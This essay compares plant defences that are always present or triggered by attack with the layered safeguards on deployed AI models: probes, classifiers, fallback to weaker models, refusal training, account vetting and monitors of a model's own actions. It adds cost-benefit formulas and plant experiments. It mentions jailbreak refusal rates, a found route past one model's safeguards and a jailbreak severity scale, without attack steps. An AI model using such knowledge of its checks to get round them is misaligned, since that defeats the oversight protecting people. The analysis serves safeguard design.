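# Always-on and triggered safeguards in deployed AI, compared with plant defences

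## Permanent and triggered defences in plants and in AI systems

Plants cannot run from the insects that eat them or the microbes that infect them, so they depend on defences in their own tissues. Permanent defences, which biologists call constitutive, are present whether or not an attack is under way. Triggered defences, which biologists call induced, start or strengthen only after a sign of attack. A young pine, for example, has defensive chemicals in its tissues before any insect arrives and makes more once something starts to feed on it.

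Companies that offer AI models to the public face a similar choice. A model that can help a programmer repair software can also help a criminal break into it, so the company has to decide which protections to apply to everybody and which to apply only when something looks wrong. Ecologists have studied the plant version of this problem for about fifty years, but their findings may not all hold when the attackers are people and the defences are software.

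Macmillan's *Allocating Resources to Defense*, part of a biology textbook, gives the usual explanation for why plants have both permanent and triggered defences. A plant cannot use the same resources for defence and for growth or reproduction, so it does best to keep permanent defences against constant threats and mount others only when an uncommon threat appears. Optimal defence theory, one of several cost-benefit hypotheses that *High herbivore pressure favors constitutive over induced defense* traces to McKey, Rhoades and other ecologists, generalises this reasoning. It assumes that defence uses up resources, and that natural selection therefore favours plants that use them where they bring the most benefit.

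*Testing the optimal defense hypothesis in nature* sums up the broad version of optimal defence theory as the claim that plants allocate defences in any way that is adaptive. It is difficult to think of an observation that would count against this claim. Narrower, testable versions predict that a plant will put more defence into tissues that herbivores attack more often, and into tissues whose loss would hurt it most, such as growing tips and flowers. Even these predictions are hard to check because ecologists have trouble measuring the costs and benefits or even defining them, as Bass (2025) points out in *Cutting the defense budget*. Triggered defences may also have evolved for reasons other than saving resources. *Bringing Fundamental Insights of Induced Resistance to Agricultural Management of Herbivore Pests* lists optimal defence theory as one of three compatible explanations for their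 evolution.

### One request and the safeguards it meets

Suppose a software tester uploads a compiled program (the version a computer runs, without the human-readable source code) to Claude Fable 5.1, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, and asks it to find the security holes. This request is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic distinguishes the tester from an intruder by who is doing the work and with whose permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists the request as blocked, because searching compiled programs for holes is more commonly an attacker's technique. Anthropic allows the same request for source code.

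One safeguard has acted before the tester types anything. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under another name, Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, but only to people and organisations it has vetted. The tester has an ordinary account and so gets Fable. (Anthropic kept this division when it upgraded both to version 5.2 in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

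While the model processes the request, a probe screens it. The probe is a detector that needs very little computation, because it turns the model's internal activations, numbers the model already computes to produce an answer, into a score. Anthropic runs this probe on all traffic. Anything the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a classifier, a separate model that scores exchanges for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cascade" for a detector that needs little computation followed by one that needs more. The two scores together determine whether the system blocks the request.

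If a check blocks the tester's request, the system usually reruns it on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing outright. It shows a notice of the switch and leaves the conversation on Opus until the user changes it back. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a block can come before the answer or partway through it. The checks also cover files, search results and everything else the model reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

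If the detectors had missed the request, Fable itself might still have refused it, because refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests without outside help. Whatever happens in the conversation, Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that span many requests. Analysing traffic after the event in this way is called offline monitoring.

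OpenAI protects its GPT-6 Astra model with much the same layers as Anthropic uses. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection with action against abusers. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitoring systems take in more context. A set of classifiers also checks Astra's own reasoning and actions for unauthorised steps and stops them automatically.

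### Sensing and responding

Fable's classifier system combines permanent detection with a triggered response, so neither "always-on" nor "triggered" describes all of it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the predecessor of 5.1, in June 2026, its safety checks ran on every request, but Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Every triggered response depends on a detector that runs all the time, because the response begins with a cue, such as chewing damage or a classifier's score, and something must already be in place to detect it. Later detectors in the chain can be triggered too. Fable's cybersecurity classifier checks only what the probe escalates, and OpenAI widens its monitoring only after an account starts to look risky.

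Plants are under the same constraint. According to Macmillan, the hormone jasmonic acid signals damage from a chewed leaf to the rest of the plant, and plants that cannot make it do not mount a plant-wide defence and suffer more damage. Better evidence about the detectors themselves comes from a study of tomato and potato cited by Poque, Sandroni and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-facility, high-temporal-resolution phenomics of growth–defence allocation responses in potato*. The study looked at resistance genes, many of which code for receptors that recognise microbes. Most of these genes were active at a low level, and only about 10% changed their activity during infection, so the receptors seem mostly to be in place beforehand. Poque and colleagues infer that resistance probably burdens the plant through the upkeep of the receptors, the responses they set off, or both. They leave open whether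 breeding several such genes into one plant multiplies the burden.

The type of threat detected can also determine the response. Coyote tobacco, a wild relative of tobacco from the American West, responds to most chewing insects, and to being cut with scissors, by making nicotine, a poison that takes nitrogen to produce. The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar, can eat nicotine and get rid of it. When the plant recognises chemicals in hornworm saliva, it makes less nicotine and releases scents that attract insects that prey on the hornworm's eggs and larvae. *Induced resistance to herbivory and the intelligent plant* (Kessler and Mueller, 2024) explains that hornworm feeding activates the jasmonate and ethylene hormone pathways at once, and that together they reduce nicotine production. Fable's fallback matches responses to threats in a similar but cruder way. As of September 2026, flagged biology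 requests went to Claude Opus 5 and flagged hacking requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

The table puts both questions to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Is the detector always running? | Is the response always applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before access (Mythos) | It needs no detector of attacks | Yes, to everyone who has not passed |
| Refusal training | Yes; the model's own reading of each request | No; the model declines only some requests |
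| Probe | Yes, on all traffic | No; it escalates only what it flags |
| Classifier behind a probe | No; only on escalated traffic | No; it blocks only part of that traffic |
| Fallback to a weaker model | It has none of its own and relies on the classifier | No; only after a block |
| Offline monitoring | Storage is constant; analysis comes later | No; only when a pattern of misuse turns up |
| Stricter treatment of risky accounts | It relies on an earlier assessment of the account | Yes for those accounts, no for the rest |
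| Monitor of the model's own actions | Yes, whenever the model uses tools | No; it stops only suspect actions |

Vetting is the only entry that works like bark or thorns, because it obstructs everyone whether or not there is any sign of attack. Most safeguards that an engineer would call always-on combine a detector that always runs with a response that runs only when the detector triggers it.

Separating the two also lets us compare running costs exactly. Let *r* be the cost of applying the response to one request, *s* the cost of running the detector on one request, and *p* the share of requests on which the response fires, including false alarms. A permanent defence costs *r* per request and a triggered one costs *s* + *pr*. The triggered defence is cheaper only if *s* < (1 − *p*)*r*, that is, if the detector costs less than the responses it avoids.

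A probe meets this condition easily, since it reuses numbers the model has already computed. The monitor of Astra's actions meets it less easily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor runs on all tool-using work in the public deployment, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI's stated goal is for future models to behave so well that the monitor never fires. If OpenAI achieves this, *p* falls to zero while *s* stays the same. The inequality also leaves out the harm from attacks that the detector misses or catches late, which could easily outweigh everything it includes.

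### Refusal training as a hard case

Refusal training seems permanent because it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody has to switch it on. But its effect is visible only on some requests, and a user who never asks for anything dangerous may never notice it.

Biologists face the same ambiguity and classify a defence by what the plant does. Coyote tobacco carries the genes for nicotine all its life, but biologists class the extra nicotine it makes after damage as a triggered defence. By the same rule, a model's refusal is a triggered response, and its ability to recognise what it should refuse is permanent.

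Test results fit this reading. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's training was in its weights for every prompt, but it still failed to refuse 8.5% of them. Either it did not recognise what was being requested, or it recognised the request and complied anyway. An engineer cannot tell which happened from the refusal rate. This is a drawback of having the detector and the response in one network, since a separate classifier would give a score the engineer could check.

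OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company flags as potentially high risk, which makes the safeguard harder to classify as always-on or triggered. The model's ability to refuse is always on, but the range of requests it refuses depends on the account, and each refusal depends on the request.

The intuition that trained refusals are more permanent than filters still has some merit. Anthropic can lift a classifier for a vetted customer without changing the model, which is roughly what Mythos is. A trained refusal stays in the weights for every customer unless the developer has also trained the model to have a way of loosening it.

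### How much the comparison can support

Since the 1990s, Stephanie Forrest and other computer scientists have modelled intrusion detection on the vertebrate immune system. In AI safety, Baldi and Segerie match safeguards to the things that restrain human intelligence, including inborn empathy, upbringing, law and the police. They do not discuss plants, or when a defence should be permanent rather than triggered. They acknowledge that their parallel has limits, one being that AI systems can multiply quickly and exactly, while brains cannot. AI systems differ from plants in the same way. In August 2026, two months after launch, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for Fable 5 and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, whereas a pine lineage needs generations to change what its seedlings inherit.

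A more serious difference is who bears the burden of a defence and who benefits from it. Kessler and Mueller treat maximising fitness, roughly survival and reproduction, as the ultimate goal of any organism, and judge a plant's responses by what they contribute to it. A plant that uses resources to make nicotine protects its own leaves, whereas AI safeguards burden some people to protect others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate biologists. The company accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic, and most victims of a biological weapon would be neither its customers nor its staff. Anthropic also charges users for certain requests that its biology classifier stops before any answer appears, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks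 on the safeguards. A classifier can therefore be a small burden on the company but a large one on a toxicologist, and there is no common measure like fitness for adding up the two.

A defence that has lasted in a wild plant is at least weak evidence that plants without it did worse, but the existence of an AI safeguard does not show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before. Government pressure seems to explain the new classifier better than any damage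 from an attack.

Some reasoning about plant defences also applies to AI systems, although plants are no guide to how strict a company should be. For example, a triggered defence saves resources if attacks are rare and detection takes few resources. This holds for any defender once someone has decided whose burdens count. Experiments on plants can show that such conditions matter for living defenders, but finding out whether they matter for a particular classifier requires data on that classifier.

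## How often attacks come and how much they destroy

The usual explanation for the split, that frequent attack favours permanent defence and rare attack favours triggered defence, rests on four premises:

1. A permanent defence costs the plant something even when nothing is feeding on it.
2. A triggered defence avoids most of that cost between attacks.
3. A triggered defence does worse during an attack, because the plant loses tissue before the response is ready and also pays for the signalling that starts it.
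4. Damage now is a reliable sign of more damage to come. Otherwise the response would protect the plant against an attack that was already over.

A triggered defence therefore saves something in every quiet period and loses something in every attack. Suppose that attacks come in a share *π* of periods. Let *c* be the cost of a permanent defence in a quiet period, and Δ the extra loss that a plant with only a triggered defence suffers in an attack. The permanent defence is better when

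*π*Δ > (1 − *π*)*c*,

which is the same as saying that *π* exceeds *c*/(*c* + Δ). If the extra loss equals the standing cost, the balance tips when attacks come half the time. If the extra loss is 99 times the standing cost, it tips at 1%. Damage matters as much as frequency, even though most short statements of the argument mention only frequency. Tiffin (2006) puts cost beside frequency in a summary of the mathematical models, which favour triggered defence when defences are costly, attack is improbable, or both.

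The argument fails without its third premise, that the risk of attack varies between years. Åström and Lundberg (1994), in *Plant defence and stochastic risk of herbivory*, compared a permanent defence, fixed at one level for all years, with an idealised triggered defence that adjusts to each year's risk immediately and without using extra resources. When the risk was the same every year, the two did equally well. A higher risk raised the best level of defence but did not make a permanent defence better than a triggered one. When the risk varied between years, the triggered defence did better, and its advantage grew as the variation increased.

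Their equations also show how much fitter a plant with a triggered defence can be than one with a fixed defence. This example uses their example values for survival, fecundity and the cost of defence, and assumes that protection rises in proportion to the amount of defence. If herbivores find the plant with probability 0.5 every year, the best level of defence is three-quarters of the maximum for both strategies, and both reach a fitness of about 0.61. If the probability is instead 0.1 in half the years and 0.9 in the rest, the average is unchanged, but the triggered plant uses no defence in the low-risk years and the maximum in the high-risk years. Its long-run fitness is then about 0.73, compared with about 0.61 for the best fixed level.

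Under steady attack, a triggered defence loses the advantage of waiting. Permanent defence then does better only because real triggered defences start late and have overheads of their own.

### A model of frequency, persistence and damage

Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2015) combined these quantities in a model in *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics*. The model covers immune systems in general, from bacteria to vertebrates, but they give much of plants' inborn immunity as an example of permanent defence.

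In the model, a pathogen appears from one generation to the next with probability *α* and disappears with probability *β*. Its frequency, *π* = *α*/(*α* + *β*), is the share of generations in which it is present. Its characteristic time, −1/ln(1 − *α* − *β*), measures its persistence. Of two pathogens that are each present half the time, one may come and go almost every generation while the other stays for twenty generations and then vanishes for twenty.

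An organism without protection loses 3 when the pathogen is present and nothing when it is absent. An organism with protection loses a smaller amount, *d*, when the pathogen is present, but maintaining the protection also causes a loss when the pathogen is absent. According to the paper's appendix, these losses subtract from the logarithm of the expected number of offspring, so a loss of 1 cuts the number of offspring to about 37% of what it would have been, and a loss of 3 cuts it to about 5%.

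Better protection during an attack means greater losses when there is no attack. In the published example, an organism that loses *d* in an attack loses (1.8 − *d*)/(*d* − 0.2) without one. An organism that keeps almost no defence ready loses 1.8 in an attack and nothing otherwise. Vertebrates do roughly this when they multiply a few specialised immune cells after an infection. An organism that keeps a full defence ready loses 1 whether or not the pathogen turns up. One with an intermediate defence might lose 1.4 in an attack and 1/3 otherwise.

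For a pathogen that comes and goes quickly, Mayer and colleagues find that offspring should always inherit the protection. Every organism then has it, and the average cost per generation is

*πd* + (1 − *π*)(1.8 − *d*)/(*d* − 0.2).

Because costs subtract from log growth, the population with the lowest average cost grows fastest in the long run. Setting the derivative with respect to *d* to zero gives

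*d* = 0.2 + √(1.6(1 − *π*)/*π*).

This solution applies only when *d* is between 1 and 1.8. *d* is 1.8 when *π* is 1/2.6 (about 0.38), and 1 when *π* is 1/1.4 (about 0.71). The population does best with no standing investment when the frequency is below 0.38, a full permanent defence when it is above 0.71, and an intermediate level of permanent defence between the two. The table gives the average cost at three frequencies.

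| Share of generations with the pathogen | No protection | No standing investment | Full permanent defence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.00 | No standing investment |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | A mixture, at 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 2.40 | 1.44 | 1.00 | Full permanent defence |

The mixture beats the better of the two extremes by only 0.04 here. The loss of 3 that an unprotected organism suffers does not affect either threshold, because once every organism has some protection, the choice between a permanent and a triggered defence depends on how much more damage the permanent one prevents.

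The exact thresholds come from an invented cost curve, so they are not measurements. The same calculation gives thresholds of about 0.36 and 0.69 for another curve in the appendix, on which an equally strong defence costs more to keep ready. Multiplying every cost by the same factor does not change either threshold, as long as it is still best for all offspring to inherit the protection. Mayer and colleagues found that changes of this kind moved the boundaries between strategies but did not change their order.

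The result is more complicated for a pathogen that stays for many generations, because a population then does better if some offspring lose the protection. If the pathogen is also common, other offspring should gain protection at random, so that the population always has both protected and unprotected members. If it is rare, organisms should gain protection when they meet it and then pass it on, as bacteria do with the CRISPR system, which stores pieces of viral DNA. This part of the model does not carry over well to AI companies, because a company cannot let half its AI systems fail and build new ones from the rest.

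Whether a triggered defence is ever the best choice also depends on how effective it is. *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2017) calculates exactly where the best strategy changes when attacks are independent from one generation to the next. If a triggered defence is only slightly less effective than a permanent one, it is the best choice over a range of attack frequencies. If it gives up too much effectiveness, it is not the best choice at any frequency. The best strategy then shifts, as the pathogen becomes more common, from no protection to a mix of unprotected and permanently protected individuals, and finally to permanent protection for everyone.

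### Tests on parsnips and rainforest trees

Ecologists can test the argument within a single plant. The parts that herbivores attack often should have stronger permanent defences, and respond less to damage, than the parts they rarely attack.

Zangerl and Rutledge tested this in 1996 on wild parsnip, whose tissues contain toxins called furanocoumarins. They measured how much toxin the roots, leaves and reproductive parts contained before damage and how much more each made afterwards. The reproductive parts, which insects attack most, started with high levels and increased them little, while the roots, which insects seldom attack, started with low levels and increased them strongly. *High herbivore pressure favors constitutive over induced defense* cites the study as evidence that triggered defence is associated with a low probability of attack, and that wild plants with more of one kind of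 defence have less of the other.

Comparing parts of the same plant rules out differences in climate, soil and ancestry, but it does not fully separate the frequency of attacks from the damage they do. A parsnip needs its flowers to make seeds, so the parts that insects attack most are also among those whose loss harms the plant most. Frequent attacks or severe damage alone would lead an ecologist to expect permanent defences there.

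*High herbivore pressure favors constitutive over induced defense* describes a field experiment at the high end of the range, on saplings of four species of *Inga*, a common rainforest tree, on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Young *Inga* leaves are soft and full of protein, and they typically lose more than a quarter of their area in the few weeks before they toughen. Even a day's delay in defending such a leaf could lead to substantial damage. The researchers put caterpillars on some saplings and kept others free of them. After five to nine days, leaves with caterpillars had lost an average of 27% of their area, and the others had lost 0.05%.

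Most of the chemical defences hardly changed. Saponins, soap-like toxins that two of the species make, did not increase. Phenolics, a family of compounds that includes tannins, stayed level in two species and rose by 21% and 33% in the other two. Tyrosine, an amino acid that is poisonous in high doses, showed the only large change. It roughly doubled, from 3.7% to 7.3% of the leaf's dry weight, in the only species that uses it as a defence.

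These results fit the prediction, although less neatly than the title suggests. The percentage increase in phenolics is small, partly because *Inga* leaves already contain so much. Some studies of other woody plants reported that phenolics more than doubled, but the absolute rise in those studies averaged 2.7% of dry weight, compared with about 3% in the two *Inga* species that responded.

Young *Inga* leaves may also respond weakly to attack for a different reason. Defensive compounds already make up about half of their dry weight, and the leaves may be unable to hold more without poisoning themselves. Tyrosine may be an exception because the tree can break it down and reuse it. If this limit explains the weak response, frequent attack explains only why the permanent level is high.

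The experiment also had no comparison group of trees that herbivores seldom attack. The closest substitute is a comparison among the four *Inga* species. Herbivores found 29% of young leaves in the fast-expanding species and 38% in the slow-expanding ones, and only the fast-expanding species raised their phenolics. This difference is in the predicted direction, but each group had only two species. The paper also lists work by Thaler and Karban, and by Rasmann and Agrawal, as exceptions to the general pattern.

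### Whether the theory could fail a test

A sceptic could say that ecologists would have explained any result. If the *Inga* leaves had responded strongly, someone could have replied that even heavy attack varies from week to week, and used Åström and Lundberg's equations to argue that this variation favours triggered defence.

Heath et al. (2014) accept the criticism, from a 2003 review by Stamp, that optimal defence theory is hard to falsify. They also give the usual reply that the theory has done well at predicting how strongly plants defend highly valued tissues such as flowers and seeds, citing the parsnip study as evidence for seeds. But *Testing the optimal defense hypothesis in nature* reports that few studies have compared vegetative with reproductive tissues and that their results are inconclusive. It finds repeated support for the theory in comparisons among vegetative tissues,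 such as leaves of different ages.

Tests of the theory also rely on stand-ins for benefits that are hard to measure. Moreira, Zas and Sampedro (2012), in *Differential Allocation of Constitutive and Induced Chemical Defenses in Pine Tree Juveniles*, tested the theory on young Monterey pines because ecologists had rarely tested it on long-lived woody plants. They measured resin and phenolic compounds in the needles and in two stem tissues, at three heights, and used nitrogen content as a stand-in for the value of each tissue. This choice is reasonable, but if defences do not follow nitrogen content, a supporter of the theory can defend it by saying that nitrogen was the wrong stand-in.

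Frequency of attack is easier to measure. An ecologist can count how often insects attack roots and flowers, then check whether the parts attacked less often respond more strongly. The parsnip study could have found the opposite, so the claim about frequency is better supported than the broad theory it belongs to, though it still depends on few experiments.

Ecologists count attacks on plants that already have defences, so they can't tell from a low count whether insects seldom come across a root or avoid it because it tastes bad. Companies have the same problem when they count attacks on a model that already has safeguards.

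### Why frequency alone favours triggering in AI

For an AI company, the natural unit is the request. Let *a* be the share of requests that are attacks, *h* the harm that a safeguard prevents per attack, and *r* the cost of applying it to one request, including the cost to a user who loses a useful answer. Applying the safeguard to every request pays when

*a* × *h* > *r*.

This compares a permanent safeguard with having none. Comparing it with a triggered safeguard is a stricter test. The triggered safeguard has an overhead of *s* + *pr* per request, for its detector and its occasional responses, so the permanent one's benefit has to outweigh only the extra overhead, (1 − *p*)*r* − *s*. But *h* also shrinks, because it now counts only the harm that the triggered safeguard would miss or stop too late.

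Published figures give a rough idea of *a*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* repeats the company's launch figure that under 5% of sessions were flagged, and many of those were surely harmless. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85%. Unless that cut let many real attacks through, attacks were at most a small minority of what the old biology classifier flagged.

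The figure leaves out attacks that the classifiers missed, but there would have to be an enormous number of those to bring the attack share near 38%, the point at which any standing investment first becomes worthwhile in the worked example above. That threshold depends on a made-up cost curve, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is wide enough that the details hardly matter. If frequency were the only consideration, companies would use triggered safeguards for nearly everything.

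A permanent safeguard therefore needs a different justification, either that it prevents very large harm or that it costs almost nothing per request. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a million is an attack. A safeguard that costs one cent per request breaks even if it prevents $10,000 of harm per attack. If it costs a hundredth of a cent, $100 is enough. If it withholds an answer worth $10 to the user on each request, it has to prevent $10 million of harm per attack. Few frauds against individuals are that large, but a deliberately released epidemic could do many times that much harm.

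Plants are a poor guide to harms of that size. Long-run growth is an average over a great many generations (Mayer and colleagues simulated at least a million to estimate it), and natural selection has shaped plant defences over a similarly long history of pathogen attacks. A company has no such record of biological attacks carried out with its model, so it has to estimate *h* by judgement. Two careful people could put it at ten million dollars and ten billion, and they would reach opposite decisions from the same inequality.

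### Dividing protection by topic

A single value of *a* for all traffic hides large differences between topics. Attackers may send only one in a million requests overall but most of the requests for working ransomware. Attacks are frequent within that topic and banning it does little harm to legitimate users, so the company can block the whole topic without waiting for further signs of bad intent. A classifier still has to recognise the topic, so the system as a whole remains triggered, but within the topic the block is always on.

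*Distributing Defenses* models mathematically how organisms divide limited defences among several assets, such as a plant's tissues or an ant colony's nests. The best division depends on each asset's value, its risk of attack and its defendability, which is roughly how much defending it helps. A valuable asset may therefore not deserve the most protection if protection barely helps.

After bringing Fable 5 back from its suspension, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests. The sorting follows a logic similar to that of plant defences, though Anthropic makes no comparison to biology.

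| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; removing stolen data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins to check security); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
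| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic's prohibited list includes some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as ways of evading antivirus software. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they can do great harm and often turn up in real attacks.

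Blocking is hardest to justify with the inequality in the high-risk dual use category. Penetration testing is everyday work for security professionals, so blocking it disrupts a lot of legitimate work, and the topic of a request is a poor guide to who is asking. Anthropic blocks it because the possible harm is high and the company cannot yet tell professionals from intruders well enough. In the low-risk category, Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of requests as a safety margin, to keep more dangerous ones from slipping through.

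Software flaws show why *h* has to be the harm prevented, not the harm done. If many other models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it hardly slows an attacker, but it does stop a defender who wanted to fix it. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it, but one that does so today rates zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

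This reasoning makes sense for each company individually, but it could increase total harm across the industry. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, every other developer's safeguards prevent less harm, and by the same reasoning each of them has less reason to keep blocking.

### Matching protection to the model

Anthropic applies stricter biology safeguards to its more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 does not fall back to a weaker model on questions about biology or chemistry. Its safeguards in these areas resemble those of the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, which send dual-use requests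 in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also pass a large fraction of dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, and Anthropic does not currently recommend either Fable model for professional biology research or drug development. A toxicologist who sends the same question to Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 may therefore get both answers from Opus 5.

The toxicologist's question is equally likely to be an attack in both cases, but if it is one, the more capable model could do more harm. So in biology, at least, Anthropic sets its rules by severity. The comparison is imperfect, because a more capable model may also attract more determined attackers, which would raise both *a* and *h*.

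Anthropic applies the principle separately in each domain. Opus 5.5 has classifiers for a few tasks in developing advanced language models, while Opus 5 has none for these tasks. In cybersecurity, both models have similar rules, and requests to generate exploits or carry out penetration tests can trigger a fallback from either model to Opus 4.8. Both also block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, with no fallback. This last rule is unusual among the safeguards because it protects Anthropic from being copied. Like a plant defending itself, the company gets the benefit and bears at least some of the drawbacks.

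Setting rules one domain at a time works well if the risks are separate. Mayer and colleagues explicitly assume that the losses from different pathogens add up, so they can find the best defence against each pathogen on its own. Jailbreaks can violate this assumption, because a technique that works on many different tasks lets an attacker carry out every step of an operation, including steps that look minor in isolation. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's draft scale scores a jailbreak's breadth separately. A company that considered only the harm within each domain when setting its rules would make several of them too lenient.

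## What a defence costs when nobody attacks

The break-even point between permanent and triggered defence depends on how much a plant or company loses by keeping a permanent defence running when nobody attacks. Ecologists find this loss hard to measure because a plant that has just switched on its defences has usually also had part of a leaf eaten. Comparing it with an undamaged plant mixes the effect of the response with the effect of the damage. Companies can count the requests their safeguards block, but they can't easily tell which customers left because of those blocks.

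### Kinds of cost

In *Costs of Resistance in Plants*, Cipollini, Walters and Voelckel (2014) distinguish four kinds of cost and treat the ability to respond as a further cost.

An allocation cost is the growth or seed that a plant gives up by putting resources into defence. This cost is especially high for toxins that contain nitrogen, such as nicotine, because a plant can take up only a limited amount of nitrogen and also needs it for proteins. The AI counterpart is the computing power that a safeguard uses and the delay it adds.

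Autotoxicity is damage that a defence does to the plant's own metabolism. Safety training has a similar effect if it makes a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety.

Ecological costs arise through other species. Strauss and colleagues (1999), in *Ecological costs of plant resistance to herbivores in the currency of pollination*, considered how a defence might deter pollinators, which may avoid a well-defended plant if toxins get into its flowers or if it offers less nectar. A defence can also help pollination. Cipollini and colleagues describe coyote tobacco engineered to lack nicotine, which had more trouble with nectar robbers and flower-eating insects. Pollinators visited most when a plant had both nicotine and its usual floral scent. A defence can hurt the plant's allies too, as when the hairs of wild tomato kill insects that prey on its pests. *Bringing Fundamental Insights of Induced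 Resistance to Agricultural Management of Herbivore Pests* ranks ecological costs above metabolic ones. The closest match in AI is refusing harmless requests, including those from security professionals and biologists whose work protects other people.

Opportunity costs come from competition. A defence may use few resources and slow growth only briefly, but a neighbour can get ahead in that time. In one experiment, undefended tobacco plants made more seed capsules beside a defended neighbour than beside an undefended one. A user who leaves for good after a refusal is a loss of this kind, and it may be much larger than the value of the refused answer.

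Finally, being able to respond is itself a burden. Wild radish families that raised their defensive chemicals more strongly after damage had lower fitness when nothing was eating them. Similarly, a company has to pay to run a detector that screens all traffic, even if the detector never finds an attack.

### Switching on the defences of wild tobacco

In *Jasmonate-induced responses are costly but benefit plants under attack in native populations*, Baldwin (1998) gave plants methyl jasmonate, a form of the hormone that signals damage, so that they switched on their defences without losing any leaf. This separated the effects of the defence response from those of being eaten.

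Baldwin worked with coyote tobacco in Utah and Nevada. The species grows after wildfires because chemicals in wood smoke make its seeds germinate. Herbivores are scarce in the first season after a fire and more common in the next, so he could choose sites with different risks of attack. He marked 745 pairs of plants matched for size. He gave one plant in each pair two doses of the hormone in the soil at its base, about two weeks apart, and gave the other water. He chose a dose that raised nicotine about as much as a standard wound did. At the end of the season he estimated how many viable seeds each plant had produced, which is a good measure of fitness because coyote tobacco is an annual.

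The treatment worked as a defence. In a feeding trial, grasshoppers ate about ten times as much from untreated leaves as from treated ones. The treatment's effect on seed output depended on how heavily herbivores attacked the plants.

| Where the plants grew | Attack | Treated plants compared with untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced and sprayed plot | None | 26% fewer viable seeds |
| One-year-old burn, site B | Under 5% of leaf area lost | 17% fewer seed capsules |
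| One-year-old burn, site A, all surviving pairs | Moderate | 11% more viable seeds |
| Site A, pairs in which both plants escaped | Little | 20% fewer viable seeds |
| Site A, pairs in which both lost at least a fifth of their leaf area | Moderate | 16–18% more |
| Site A, pairs in which only the untreated plant lost that much | Moderate | 58–60% more |
| Two-year-old burn | Heavy; 81% of plants died without setting seed | No significant difference among survivors |

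At another two-year-old burn, no pairs survived to set seed. Baldwin also pulled half the leaf area off some young plants, which cut their seed output by 27%. Switching on the defences when nothing was attacking reduced seed output by about as much. Nicotine probably accounts for some of that reduction, since it ties up about 6% of the nitrogen in a plant with its defences on.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the break-even attack rate. At site A, herbivores attacked the untreated plant in 185 of the surviving pairs, and its treated partner made on average about 850 more seeds. In the 43 pairs that escaped attack, the treated plant made 1,476 fewer. The formula *c*/(*c* + Δ) then gives 1,476/(1,476 + 850), or about 63%. This leaves out 13 pairs in which only the treated plant lost much leaf, where seed output did not differ significantly. Herbivores attacked the untreated plant in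 77% of the surviving pairs, so having the defence on early gave a net benefit there.

An untreated plant could still switch on its own defences once something bit it, so the treated plant mostly gained time. This makes the experiment closer than it looks to a comparison of permanent and triggered defences. The estimate covers only pairs that survived at one site in one year, and it probably overstates the harm a permanent defence does to a plant. Jasmonate changes much more in a plant than its defences, and Baldwin expected permanent defences to be less harmful because natural selection can act on them more precisely.

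Zavala and Baldwin (2004), in *Fitness benefits of trypsin proteinase inhibitor expression in Nicotiana attenuata*, dealt with this problem by changing a single defence. They engineered coyote tobacco to make less of a protein that interferes with insects' digestion, and restored the protein in a natural mutant that lacked it. In the greenhouse, plants with little or none of the protein made more seed capsules than the others when nothing attacked them, but fewer when hornworms fed on them.

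### How general the costs are

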